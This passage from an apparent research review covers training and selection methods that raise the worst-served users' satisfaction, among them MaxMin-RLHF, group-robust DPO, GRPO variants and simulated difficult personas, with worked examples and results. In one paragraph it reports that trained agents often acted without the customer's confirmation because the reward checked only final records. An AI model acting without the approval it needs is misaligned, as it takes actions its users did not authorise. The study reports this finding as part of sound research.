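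The comparison shows that searching word by word can beat choosing from four finished statements. It doesn't isolate the effect of the worst-case objective, because the best-of-four baseline also selected for the least satisfied user and no version selected for the average. The search methods also had an advantage because they were scored on the measure they optimised.

It is uncertain whether that measure reflects satisfaction. In a separate check with 42 people's opinions on abortion, a statement's likelihood predicted a person's rating better when the model read more of their opinion. Blair and Larson describe the correlation as "somewhat low" even when the model read the full opinion. A direct test would have an average-case rule and a worst-case rule choose from the same candidates, then have people who took no part in the selection judge the winners.

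Blair and Larson also propose choosing between statements at random, with probabilities that maximise the product of the users' expected scores. This guarantees that no group can do better with its own share of the probability. If 40% of users formed a group, they couldn't make some members better off, and none worse off, by assigning 40% of the probability to statements they prefer. The method protects groups in proportion to their size, so a single badly served user in a large population gets little protection.

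Other recent systems represent individual users but combine their preferences differently. Freedman's simulated annotators are sets of numerical weights on six moral values, designed to resemble people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. In *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent interviews a real user and ranks statements for them, and a voting method based on pairwise majorities picks the winner. *Social Choice Foundations for Simulation-Augmented Generation* (2026) selects a set of answers that proportionally represents a pool of simulated people.

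Low and colleagues' results suggest one difficulty for a worst-case panel. Agents that wrote opinions from a stored profile produced more similar texts than agents that had just interviewed their user on the topic (average similarity of 0.745 versus 0.649). In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. If simulated users lose what makes each person unusual, the panel's lowest score will come from someone fairly typical.

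Developers can already use personas to look for badly served users. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (2026), simulated users judged assistants that control homes and cars. In two home tasks, the assistant satisfied personas who put comfort first more often than those who wanted devices to run for less time. This gap appeared whether GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash simulated the users, but results for another task, involving a breakfast stop, depended on the simulating model. A worst-k-of-N rule could use scores like these directly, but if a group appears badly served with only one simulating model, developers would first need to check that result with real people.

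## How is a model trained to raise the worst-off group's score?

Most methods of training a model for badly served users treat them as a group, because one person rarely makes enough choices between answers to train on. Much of this work starts from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually trains a reward model on people's choices and then trains the language model to score well on it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) changes both steps on egalitarian grounds. It learns one reward model per group, then trains the language model for whichever group currently has the lowest average reward.

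### Why one reward model can't represent everyone

When groups disagree, a single reward model learns a mixture of their preferences, weighted by group size. Suppose 80% of users choose answer a over answer b nine times out of ten, and the other 20% choose b nine times out of ten. Overall, a wins 74% of comparisons, so the reward model scores a about 1.05 points above b. A reward model trained only on the minority would score a 2.20 points below b.

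Chakraborty and colleagues prove a lower bound on this kind of error. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the answer, and compare the weights in the shared reward model with those in a group's own. The distance between the two is at least:

ε(1 − η)/(4D)

Here η is the group's share of the population and D is an upper limit on the size of the features. With two groups, ε is the total variation distance between their preferences, which ranges from 0 if they are identical to 1 if they are completely opposed. In the example ε is 0.8, so with D = 1 the bound is 0.16 for the minority and 0.04 for the majority.

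A theorem then extends this to the trained language model. It gives a minimum for the alignment gap, which is how much worse the shared model does for a group than a model trained only for that group. The minimum grows as the group becomes smaller or more distinctive. It shrinks when training strongly penalises a model for drifting from where it started, since both models then stay close to the starting model.

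The paper calls this an impossibility result, but the standard is demanding. Any single model that serves two groups with conflicting preferences, including one trained with MaxMin-RLHF, will fall short of a model made for one of them. The theorem is a good reason to learn separate rewards, but it doesn't show that maximising the lowest one is the right way to combine them.

### Finding the groups and training for the lowest

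Developers often don't know who belongs to which group. MaxMin-RLHF fixes the number of groups in advance and alternates between two steps, a procedure known as expectation-maximisation:

1. Assign each person to the reward model that makes their recorded choices most probable.
2. Retrain each reward model on its members' choices.

The language model π then has the following objective, where r_u is group u's reward and π_ref is the starting model:

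max over π, min over u: E[r_u(prompt, answer)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL term measures the distance between models, as in RMOD, and β sets how strongly drift is penalised. In each round, the algorithm estimates every group's average reward and updates the model for the group with the lowest. It does this with Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits the size of each update.

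Harsh marking is also a problem here, because the formula that links rewards to choices uses only the differences between rewards. Adding five points to every reward in one group's reward model doesn't change the choices it predicts, but could change which group has the lowest average. Maximising the smallest gain any group gets over the starting model's answers would avoid this.

### Did MaxMin-RLHF help the minority?

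The first experiment trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write film reviews. A sentiment classifier represented the 80% of users who wanted positive reviews, and a length rule represented the 20% who wanted short ones. Training with one reward model produced positive but long reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. This conflict is fairly easy to resolve, because a single review can satisfy both groups.

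The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, with GPT-4 simulating annotators from three pairs of groups with different preferences. When the two groups in one pair were equally large, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. When the first group was ten times larger, it predicted 71.6% of the first group's choices and 42.0% of the second's, which is worse than chance.

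GPT-4 then compared each trained model's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B, judging by each group's preferences. The table gives the percentage of wins for the first and second group in each pair:

| Pair | MaxMin-RLHF | One reward model, equal groups | One reward model, 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57.5 and 60.0 | 56.0 and 52.0 | 55.1 and 45.1 |
| 2 | 54.5 and 56.0 | 53.7 and 54.0 | 54.0 and 46.0 |
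| 3 | 57.8 and 55.6 | 55.9 and 52.6 | 56.0 and 45.0 |

MaxMin-RLHF beats the 10:1 model by 10 to 15 points for the second group. But it appears to have learned its reward models from evenly split users, so the middle column is the fairer comparison. There its lead ranges from 0.8 to 8 points. The test had only 50 prompts, so each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points. All six differences favour MaxMin-RLHF, which is encouraging, but GPT-4 both supplied the preferences and judged the answers.

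### How do the group weights move?

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024) introduced group robust preference optimisation, which does not use reward models, in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*. It builds on Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which trains a language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. For each pair, let h be the increase in the log-probability of the chosen answer since the start of training, minus the increase for the rejected answer. The DPO loss is −log σ(βh), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). It starts at 0.693 and falls as the chosen answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

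Each group's loss L_g is the average over its own pairs. The objective is to minimise the highest group loss, which the paper writes as a game:

min over π, max over α: Σ α_g L_g

The weights α_g are at least 0 and add up to 1. The algorithm gradually shifts weight toward the group with the highest loss, although putting all the weight on that group would solve the inner problem immediately. At each step, it multiplies each weight by e^(η × L_g), where η now means the step size, and then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

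Take two groups with equal starting weights, losses of 0.40 and 0.80, and η = 1:

- The first update multiplies the weights by e^0.40 = 1.49 and e^0.80 = 2.23, giving 0.746 and 1.113. After rescaling, they are 0.40 and 0.60.
- The model trains with these weights, and the losses become 0.45 and 0.70. The second update multiplies the weights by 1.57 and 2.01. After rescaling, they are 0.34 and 0.66.

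The second group's weight rises again even though its loss has fallen, because the weights depend on the total of all past losses. The weights become equal again only after the first group's loss has exceeded the second's by a total of 0.65.

In practice, the algorithm draws one pair at a time and corrects for group size. If one group has 90 pairs and the other has 10, a pair from the small group is drawn one time in ten, so its loss is multiplied by ten. The prompt also states the user's group, which lets the model answer each group differently. Group robust preference optimisation therefore partly personalises answers, while MaxMin-RLHF is meant to produce one model that suits everybody.

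The researchers prove an upper bound on how far the highest group loss is expected to exceed its lowest achievable value. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of updates, so halving it takes four times as many updates. The proof applies to the average of the models produced during training and requires the loss to be convex, as it is when training changes only the last layer of a language model.

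### Opinions from five countries

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues tested the method on survey questions about politics, religion, technology and other subjects, using answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The number of questions per country ranged from 309 for China to 712 for Japan. For each question, the preferred answer was the country's most popular option and the rejected answer was a random alternative, so minority opinions within a country had no influence. The test therefore measured whether Gemma-2B, a small model from 2024, could reproduce each country's most common opinion.

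Over five runs, the robust version had a lower maximum group loss and a higher minimum accuracy than ordinary training, and its losses were more even across countries. The algorithm raised the weights of the two groups that had the lowest accuracy before preference training began. If the groups follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data, which would show that large groups can also be served badly.

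The experiment trained add-on weights in every layer, so the convergence proof doesn't cover it. According to Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, the method has no significant advantage when groups have similar amounts of data and are about equally hard to learn.

### When the extra weight does no good

A high loss can mean that training has neglected a group, or that nobody could predict the group's choices. Suppose the second group's recorded choices are coin flips. No model can then have an expected loss below 0.693 on new pairs from that group. If the first group's loss is 0.30, ten updates from equal weights with η = 1 give the second group 98% of the weight. The model then learns almost nothing from the first group, which it could have helped.

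In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) observed a similar collapse with tasks in place of users. They trained Qwen-2.5-3B on arithmetic, logic and pattern puzzles, and moved weight towards the task with the lowest reward. The weight on the current worst task quickly rose to nearly 1, and after the early steps the arithmetic puzzles received almost none. They prevented the collapse in their experiments by adding a measure of recent improvement to each task's reward, so that a weak task that is already improving gets less extra weight. This wouldn't help with coin flips, because the measure is the same for a group that cannot improve as for one that has stalled.

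Capping the weights is a more direct protection. *TPO* (2026) makes the usual exponential update and then moves the weights back to within a fixed distance of their base values. With two equally weighted groups, a radius of 0.2 would keep either group's weight from exceeding 70% of the total. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues propose mixing the worst-case objective with the average, and giving the average 60% of the mix produces the same cap. Both methods also limit how much training can help a group that really is neglected.

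A developer could instead take each group's loss and subtract the loss that a model trained only for that group achieves on new pairs. For coin flips that baseline is also 0.693, so the noisy group would get no extra weight. This method resembles choosing by regret, and it requires training an extra model for every group.

Small groups raise the opposite problem, because a model can memorise their training data. In the example with 90 and 10 pairs, weights of 0.40 and 0.60 give each pair in the small group about 14 times the influence of a pair in the large one. If the model memorises those ten pairs, the group's training loss approaches zero and its weight falls, even though its members may still get poor answers to new prompts.

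DPO is prone to this because a dataset often records only one choice per pair, which looks like a preference of 100%. The loss then keeps falling as h grows, and the penalty for drift doesn't stop h from growing. Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), which Ramesh, Hu and colleagues used for the survey data, replaces the loss with (h − 1/(2β))². With β = 0.1, this loss is lowest at h = 5 and rises beyond that. Setting the group weights from held-back pairs should also help, because memorising the training pairs doesn't lower the loss on the held-back ones. However, ten pairs leave few to hold back.

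### Can GRPO protect the worst-off group?

Group weights don't work as intended with unmodified GRPO. Its training objective can be zero both when every answer to a prompt is right and when every answer is wrong, so it can't be used to identify the worst-off group. Ramesh, Ji and colleagues therefore set the weights from the rewards instead.

A prompt contributes nothing to the update if all its answers get the same reward. If a task produces many such prompts, raising its weight has little effect. Multi-Task GRPO keeps drawing prompts until each task has its intended share of prompts whose answers get different rewards. Raising the weight of a simulated user who gives every answer a 1 would likewise have little effect.

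On nine sets of puzzles, the version most focused on the weakest task raised accuracy on that task by 16 points over GRPO and by 6 over DAPO, a variant of GRPO that discards uninformative prompts. With Qwen2.5-7B and a mixture of mathematics, science and pattern puzzles, the gain over DAPO was 12.6 points. A program can check the answers to all these tasks. The paper does not show how well the weighting works without such checks, which would usually be unavailable with simulated users.

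*Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reweights GRPO updates, but it groups prompts by their loss. It can divide a group's loss by the group's share of the batch, so that difficult prompts don't get too little weight because they are rare.

*Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) describes Personalized GRPO, which compares each answer's reward with past rewards for users in the same preference group, instead of with rewards for other answers to the same prompt. If a group's rewards have averaged 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1, a reward of 0.5 counts as +2. In a group with an average of 0.8 and the same standard deviation, it counts as −3. A group that is hard to please can therefore still produce strong positive training signals.

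The researchers tested Personalized GRPO on predicting which film a user would watch next, grouping users with similar profiles. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 71.9% with GRPO to 75.7% with Personalized GRPO, and the gap between the best and worst groups narrowed slightly, from 12.5 points to 11.3. Variational Preference Learning, another personalisation method, reached 75.3% but with a gap of 23.2 points. The gain disappeared when the researchers assigned users to groups at random. But Personalized GRPO doesn't prioritise the worst-off group, and very small groups may supply too few rewards for a reliable history.

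GRPO can also be used with a lower-tail objective. *Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) shows that its general method includes CVaR as a special case. The tail there is the lowest-scoring answers the model might give rather than the worst-served users.

### Users whose preferences are hard to train for

Even with a perfectly accurate reward model, training may fail to satisfy some users. *To Go Far, Go Together* (Kim and Choi, 2026) studies users whose preferences are easy to predict but hard to satisfy through training. Each user is a formula that scores a simulated robot's speed, energy use or height, and each can receive a different version of the robot's controller. In one task, the satisfaction of a user whose target speed was 5 stayed at 0.001 out of 1 under ordinary training, even with eight times the smallest training budget.

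CurriPO trains a controller for poorly served users by training it for other users first. It saves every version of the controller and scores each one with every user's reward model. It then picks the worst-served user among those for whom some saved version already does reasonably well, and continues training that version for that user. A controller trained for a user who wants a moderate speed can then be the starting point for a user who wants a higher one. For the user who wanted a speed of 5, satisfaction reached 0.445, compared with 0.128 when the intermediate users came in random order.

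With 100 users and noise-free feedback on the same task, the worst-served user's satisfaction was 0.235 under CurriPO and 0.075 under the best alternative. CurriPO had the highest minimum satisfaction in 15 of 16 settings, so its gains extended to the worst-served users.

Without the "reasonably well" condition, training always targets the worst-served user, and average satisfaction across the eight settings with 100 users fell from 0.365 to 0.208. MaxMin-RLHF may have the same problem because it also trains for the lowest group in every round, although language models usually start from a much more capable state than these randomly initialised controllers. The condition also has a drawback, since training cannot target a user until some saved version serves that user tolerably.

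### Preparing for errors in the preferences

*Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) treats the preference data as uncertain and does not use groups. It trains a model to win comparisons against a rival while an adversary alters the estimated preference probabilities, within a limit on KL divergence. Moving a preference of 52% to an even split requires a divergence of 0.0008, while moving one of 80% requires 0.22, so the model learns not to rely on answers that win by a slim margin.

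This protects against noisy estimates and modest changes in who uses the system. It does little for a small minority with consistent preferences, because a 90% majority is even harder to overturn.

One experiment used continuations of film reviews and three annotator groups, defined by scoring rules that favoured detailed, concise or balanced text. The researchers varied the mix of groups and compared the robust model with NashMD, which takes the estimated preferences as given. The robust model matched or beat NashMD under at least 76.6% of the mixes on average in every combination of settings in the main comparison. This figure doesn't show how the least satisfied group fared. In a summarisation test with a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, three outside judge models chose the robust summaries in 49.2% to 73.2% of cases, and five of the six results were above 50%.

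NashMD was the only baseline in these tests. Multi-Task GRPO, Personalized GRPO and CurriPO also beat the baselines in their own papers, but none of the four methods was compared with MaxMin-RLHF or group robust preference optimisation. It is still unknown whether any of the four would help the worst-off group more than those 2024 methods.

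## Does training with difficult simulated users help difficult users?

The methods above set how much each group counts in training. Another approach has the model hold whole conversations with a range of simulated users, some of them impatient, vague or hard to follow, and learn from how those conversations turn out. Similarly, robotics researchers vary the friction and lighting in a simulator so that a robot can cope with unfamiliar conditions.

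### A trap in GRPO

GRPO judges a conversation by comparing it with others that start from the same prompt. The comparison is unfair if those conversations involve different personas. In this invented example, the assistant discusses one request four times, and its conversations with the impatient user get lower scores:

| Conversation | Score | Compared with all four | Compared within the same persona |
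|---|---|---|---|
| Patient user, better conversation | 8 | +1.39 | +1 |
| Patient user, worse conversation | 6 | +0.28 | −1 |
| Impatient user, better conversation | 5 | −0.28 | +1 |
| Impatient user, worse conversation | 3 | −1.39 | −1 |

Comparing all four conversations together reinforces the worse conversation with the patient user and discourages the better one with the impatient user. If the developer assigns personas at random, these errors tend to cancel out over many prompts and mostly add noise. That noise can still be large because each group contains only a few conversations.

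Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, avoid the problem by randomly drawing one persona for each group of five conversations.

A group of five also gives only a rough estimate of the standard deviation, by which GRPO divides. *PB-GRPO* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) keeps each prompt's own mean but pools the standard deviation across users who share a preference, such as wanting to be heard rather than advised. Suppose two conversations with one user score 0.2 and 0.8, and two conversations with another user who shares the same preference score 0.50 and 0.52. GRPO turns both pairs into −1 and +1, treating a gap of 0.6 the same as a gap of 0.02. With pooling, the first pair becomes −1.41 and +1.41, and the second −0.05 and +0.05.

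Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 128 personas with 32 hidden preferences. On 100 new personas, 63.75% of conversations reached the success threshold, compared with 54.63% for ordinary GRPO. Claude Sonnet 4 played the users and judged the conversations, and nobody checked its scores against human ratings. The method still maximises average satisfaction, and the paper doesn't report results for the worst-served personas.

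### Does a pool of difficult personas help?

Suh and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, changing only the simulated users. The simplest simulator was a model playing an ordinary user. Another version opened with a real person's message, and a further version added a pool of personas, including an impatient user, a careless typist and people who wander off topic or ask for things the assistant can't do. The last simulator was a model fine-tuned on what real people wrote in WildChat, a large collection of conversations with chatbots.

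The researchers tested each assistant on WildBench, which has 1,024 real conversations and a checklist for judging the reply to each:

| Simulated users in training | Checklist items met | Wins against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 51.1% | – |
| Role-played ordinary user | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Same, with a real opening message | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Same, with the persona pool | 57.7% | 61.3% |
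| Fine-tuned on real users | 61.5% | 68.4% |

The persona pool added little. In a direct comparison, the assistant trained with it won 51.0% of the time against the one trained with only a real opening message, with a margin of error of 2.8 points. When both were tested on the difficult personas, the assistant trained on them scored 83.8 out of 100, and the one trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 84.8 even though it hadn't been trained on them.

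A study with 283 people supports training with the fine-tuned simulator. On writing tasks, participants preferred the assistant trained with it to the untrained one 58.1% of the time, compared with 50.6% for the assistant trained with the role-played ordinary user. The study didn't include the persona-pool assistant, and its results are averages over participants, so they don't show which users benefited.

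### Personas that resemble real people

*Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (Chopra, Ghate and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result with Persona Policies, a method that searches for varied, human-like personas. A program writes several personas for each task, and a language model repeatedly edits the program. Each version is scored on how human its users seem and how well they cover the range of behaviour in real conversations. The first version varied how terse, sceptical, frustrated and ambiguous users were. Later versions gave more specific instructions, such as to give only one requested detail at a time.

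The researchers then fine-tuned Gemma 4 31B on successful conversations from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which an agent that can look up and change records serves a simulated customer. One copy learned only from conversations with the benchmark's default customer, and another from a mixture that included the new personas. The amount of data was the same. The test used 40 shop tasks and four kinds of difficult customer from another research group:

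| Training | Default | Sceptical | Incoherent | Impatient | Confused | Average of the difficult four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 15.0% | 20.0% | 18.1% |
| Default customer only | 67.5% | 15.0% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 27.5% | 21.3% |
| With varied personas | 75.0% | 17.5% | 22.5% | 20.0% | 40.0% | 25.0% |

The success rate rose by 3.7 percentage points, from 21.3% to 25.0%, which the paper describes in relative terms as a 17% gain. If each task ran once, that means six more successes in 160 conversations, five of them with the confused customer.

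Success with the sceptical customer, who was the worst served, rose by only one task, and success with the incoherent and impatient customers didn't change. When the researchers trained and tested on shop and airline tasks together, the average success rate for the four difficult customers rose from 31.7% to 34.1%, but the rate for the sceptical customer was 20.0% with or without the new personas in training.

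Chopra and colleagues also had 36 people hold 239 chats with the two trained agents, a kind of test few simulator studies include. The agent trained on varied personas succeeded in 36.4% of chats, compared with 29.5% for the other, and took fewer unwanted actions (10.2% against 18.6%). However, the difference in success has a standard error of about 6 points, and the study didn't select participants for being hard to serve.

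### What if part of the message is lost?

In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made users difficult by hiding parts of their replies from the agent. The simulated customer writes a normal reply, and a program replaces some of its sentences with the word "inaudible" before the agent reads it. The customer doesn't know what the agent missed. The customer's persona, including goals, knowledge and manner, stays the same, so this isolates the effect of lost information.

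The researchers trained two small models with GRPO and tested each with 0%, 20% and 40% of sentences masked. They used shop tasks from τ²-bench and booking tasks from ToolWOZ, which covers restaurants, hotels, trains and attractions. The percentages of successful conversations were:

| Model and masking in training | Shop, 0% | Shop, 20% | Shop, 40% | Booking, 0% | Booking, 20% | Booking, 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
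| **Qwen3.5-4B** | | | | | | |
| Untrained | 46.7 | 40.5 | 32.0 | 77.3 | 72.6 | 69.0 |
| 0% | 53.9 | 51.0 | 41.2 | 85.5 | 80.5 | 74.6 |
| 20% | 45.1 | 39.2 | 40.2 | 84.0 | 82.4 | 77.1 |
| 40% | 47.1 | 42.2 | 39.2 | 85.9 | 80.5 | 74.8 |
| **Qwen3.5-2B** | | | | | | |
| Untrained | 41.2 | 33.0 | 30.7 | 49.0 | 42.6 | 40.7 |
| 0% | 40.2 | 36.6 | 33.3 | 74.9 | 69.2 | 63.7 |
| 20% | 34.3 | 29.4 | 26.5 | 76.1 | 74.8 | 66.8 |
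| 40% | 44.4 | 40.5 | 38.9 | 71.2 | 67.7 | 62.1 |

Training with masked users didn't reliably help masked users. For the larger model on shop tasks with 40% masking, the agent trained on complete messages did slightly better than both agents trained on masked ones. Masked training did better in a few comparisons, by up to about 6 points. But three training runs with identical settings on the booking tasks differed by 6.1 points, so gains of that size could be due to chance.

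Masked training most clearly harmed users whose messages arrived complete. On shop tasks, the larger model's success with them fell from 53.9% to 45.1% or 47.1%, though it had no such loss on booking tasks. Masked training also narrowed the gap on shop tasks between complete and heavily masked messages, from 12.7 points to 4.9 or 7.9. A developer who tracked only that gap would see an improvement, even though the gap narrowed because success fell for users with complete messages.

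Mixing the three masking levels, or raising the level gradually, made no clear difference for the larger model with 40% masking. For the smaller model on booking tasks, both schedules lowered performance for users with complete messages by 9 to 11 points.

The persona trap doesn't explain these results, because all the conversations about a task used the same masking pattern. Asking more often wasn't enough to fix the problem. When the agents were told that the customer's reply might be incomplete, they asked five times as often after a masked turn, but success on booking tasks changed by less than 2 points.

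Bao and colleagues also replayed 150 booking conversations from a point where masking seemed to have removed a needed detail. Restoring the lost reply raised the average reward by 11 points. Asking the customer once to repeat it recovered 41% of that gain overall and 25% in the 105 cases that passed a later check. Asking every time something was masked recovered only 12%.

Training with fully audible customers made the agent more likely to act without confirmation, a side effect that the success rate doesn't capture. When masking hid the customer's "yes" on a shop task, the untrained agent went ahead 18% of the time and the trained agent 78%. The reward depended only on the final state of the shop's records, so the agent lost no reward by skipping the confirmation.

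### Giving credit to single turns

GRPO gives every turn in a conversation the same credit, so a sensible question in a failed conversation gets the same penalty as the mistake that ruined it. State-Grouped Policy Optimization (STAGPO), which Bao and colleagues propose, adds credit for individual turns in four steps:

1. Before each action, the agent writes a hidden note on what the task needs, what is missing and what it has tried.
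2. A program reduces the note to a short label, such as "booking a restaurant; area, food and party size known; last search returned results".
3. If at least three of the eight conversations about a task reach the same label, the program compares what happened next. A success counts for 0.95 to the power of the number of turns remaining, so quicker successes count for more.
4. The difference from the average for that label, divided by the standard deviation of the task's rewards, becomes extra credit for that turn.

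Suppose half of the eight conversations succeed, so that ordinary GRPO gives every turn +1 or −1. Three of them reach a point where the agent doesn't know the day of the booking:

| What the agent does | Value | Extra credit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the day, succeeds 3 turns later | 0.86 | +0.65 | +1.65 |
| Asks for the day, succeeds 6 turns later | 0.74 | +0.41 | +1.41 |
| Tries to book without the day and fails | 0 | −1.06 | −2.06 |

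If most conversations fail once the day has been lost, the average for that label is low, so a turn that rescues one of them earns more credit. Like the single-persona fix, the method compares similar cases with each other.

On booking tasks with 40% masking in both training and testing, STAGPO raised the smaller model's success from 72.0% with GRPO to 76.8%, and the larger model's from 74.8% to 81.5%. Users with complete messages also benefited, by 5.4 and 1.2 points. (The 72.0% is higher than the 62.1% in the table above because the training settings differed.)

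Most of this gain seems to come from better use of each conversation rather than from training with difficult users. The larger model still reached 80.8% with heavily masked users when STAGPO trained it only on complete messages, so masking during training added only 0.7 points. Masking added 3.9 points for the smaller model.

STAGPO also depends on preliminary fine-tuning on 33 of the model's own successful conversations. Without it, the smaller model scored 67.1%, below GRPO. Writing the notes without comparing turns didn't help either. STAGPO's advantage is less certain on shop tasks, because it scored 40.6% with the smaller model, while GRPO scored 39.6% after the same fine-tuning.

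### Why do the results differ?

The two studies made users difficult in different ways. A persona that gives one detail at a time still gives the agent the information. Masking hides details that the customer believes the agent has received, so the agent has to notice that they are missing. Training may help agents more with users who communicate awkwardly than with missing information.

The training methods and model sizes also differed. Chopra and colleagues trained a 31-billion-parameter model to imitate successful conversations, which contain examples of how to handle a difficult customer. Bao and colleagues trained models with 2 and 4 billion parameters by trial and error, with a score as feedback. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time. Suh and colleagues combined difficult personas with GRPO and a small model, and their gain was also too small to distinguish from chance.

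The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because a benefit of 3.7 points would be hard to detect when training runs differ by 6 points. The positive result is subject to similar noise. The difficult customers in that experiment came from τ-Trait, a set of simulated users with exaggerated traits. In *Uncovering Robustness Weaknesses in LLM Agents via Persona Evolution with Task-Integrity Constraints* (2026), Xie, Yang and colleagues checked 872 τ-Trait conversations and found that the simulated user had made a task-critical error in 28% of them. Both of Chopra and colleagues' agents faced the same kinds of customer, so these errors probably didn't favour either agent, but they may have made some tasks impossible.

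### Searching for the personas that cause failures

Xie and colleagues look for the users an agent serves badly instead of choosing them in advance. Their method, TIPER, searches for the persona that most lowers an agent's average success while the task remains solvable. A model reads conversations between the agent and the current persona, then rewrites the persona to target a weakness in the agent. TIPER accepts the new version only if the agent does worse with it and a judge finds that few of the failures were the simulated user's fault. The search keeps several personas, and drops one when another is at least as damaging on every task and more damaging on at least one.

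The search covered seven agents and four kinds of task. Success on new tasks fell in all 28 combinations, by a median of 22.9 percentage points. GPT-5.4 dropped from 81.5% to 56.2% on telecom support, while GLM-5.2 barely changed on mathematics, from 84.5% to 83.7%. In the failed conversations, the simulated users often gave little information and added requests one at a time. Reviewers examined 150 of the failures and found that in 143 the task was valid and the agent had made an identifiable mistake.

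A persona's difficulty depends partly on which model plays it. When GPT-5.4 played both the agent and the customer, one telecom persona lowered the agent's score by 25.3 points. The same persona lowered GPT-5.4's score by only 4.3 points when DeepSeek V4 Flash played the customer, and by 4.9 when Claude Sonnet 5 did. An agent trained against such a persona might learn to handle one simulator's particular behaviour.

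TIPER finds the user with the lowest average score, as a worst-case objective requires, but doesn't train the agent to raise that score. It also doesn't account for how common such users are, whereas a worst-k-of-N objective gives a very rare persona little weight unless N is large.

### Exposure is not a worst-case objective

Adding difficult users to the training mix doesn't give them priority. Suppose an assistant scores an average of 8 with patient users, 6 with careless typists and 4 with impatient users, and meets each equally often. GRPO subtracts each group's mean, so it compares each conversation only with others involving the same persona, and all three kinds of user have about the same influence on training. A 1-of-3 objective applied to these averages would train only on the impatient users, and a 2-of-3 objective would train only on the impatient users and the careless typists.

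The single-persona fix works with such an objective if the developer keeps the raw scores. For each prompt, the developer could draw N personas, run several conversations with each and find the k personas with the lowest average scores. The developer would then discard the other groups and use GRPO to compare conversations within each of the remaining k. The selected personas would change as the model improved, like the adaptive group weights above, whereas the persona pool and the masking schedules were fixed in advance.

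Training only with heavily masked users comes closer to worst-case optimisation. Among users with 0%, 20% and 40% masking, the 40% group had the lowest success in 15 of the 16 sets of results in Bao and colleagues' table. A strict worst-case objective over these groups would therefore have put nearly all its weight on the 40% group, much as training at 40% masking did. The extra weight brought no gain for the larger model on shop tasks with plain GRPO. Its success with the 40% group was 39.2% after training at 40% masking, compared with 41.2% after training on complete messages.

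## What does the worst-case objective cost in average quality, accuracy and computation?

Choosing an answer for the worst-served users can lower the average score, favour pleasing answers over true ones, and multiply the number of model calls. These problems need separate fixes, because solving one may leave the others unchanged.

### What do the other users give up?

In the five-user table, moving from A to C lowers the mean by 0.2 and raises the mean of the two lowest scores by 1.0. Moving from A to B lowers the mean by 1.6 and raises the mean of the two lowest scores by 0.5. C beats B on both measures, so B makes sense only to a developer who cares about the single lowest score, which is 6 for B and 5 for C.

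The candidates that no other candidate beats on one measure while at least matching on the other form a frontier. A developer can trace it by averaging the k lowest of the five scores and varying k:

| k | A | B | C | D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | B |
| 2 | 5.5 | 6 | 6.5 | 5 | C |
| 3 | 6.67 | 6 | 7 | 5.67 | C |
| 4 | 7.25 | 6 | 7.25 | 6 | A and C |
| 5 | 7.6 | 6 | 7.4 | 6.8 | A |

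For each value of k, averaging the winning answers' mean and tail scores over many prompts gives one point on a graph. When choosing among finished answers, the same scores can be reused for every k, though the final figures should come from new simulated users. Producing the graph for a trained model takes much more computation because each k needs its own training run.

The frontier doesn't determine which point to choose. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) plots one for a lender, with the lender's average utility per customer on one axis and the utility of the worse-off sex, among people who repay their loans, on the other, but it offers no principled way to choose a point. A developer could limit the loss in average quality by considering only answers whose mean is within, say, 0.5 of the highest mean. In the table, only A and C meet that condition, and C has the better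 tail.

Sometimes there is no trade-off. An answer with scores of 10, 9, 9, 9 and 6 would suit every user at least as well as any of the other four, so it would win for every k. Sampling more candidates makes such an answer more likely. Noise can also hide the loss in average quality, as it probably did when DARC raised the average rating.

### Can training raise the worst score for free?

Oh, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *PerMix-RLVR*, raised the worst result without lowering the average, but they gave the personas to the answering model and not to its users. A system prompt told the model who to be, such as a kindergartener or a carpenter. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with GRPO on GSM8K, rewarding correct answers. One copy saw only the questions, while another received a randomly drawn persona with each question. The test used 16 personas that neither copy had met in training. The percentages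 of correct answers were:

| Test | Personas in training | Worst persona | Mean | Best persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | No | 84.0 | 86.1 | 87.6 |
| GSM8K | Yes | 84.9 | 86.4 | 87.0 |
| MATH500 (harder mathematics) | No | 34.0 | 46.8 | 49.6 |
| MATH500 | Yes | 41.0 | 47.1 | 48.6 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy (programming) | No | 21.8 | 26.4 | 30.3 |
| LiveCodeBench, easy | Yes | 23.2 | 26.4 | 30.3 |

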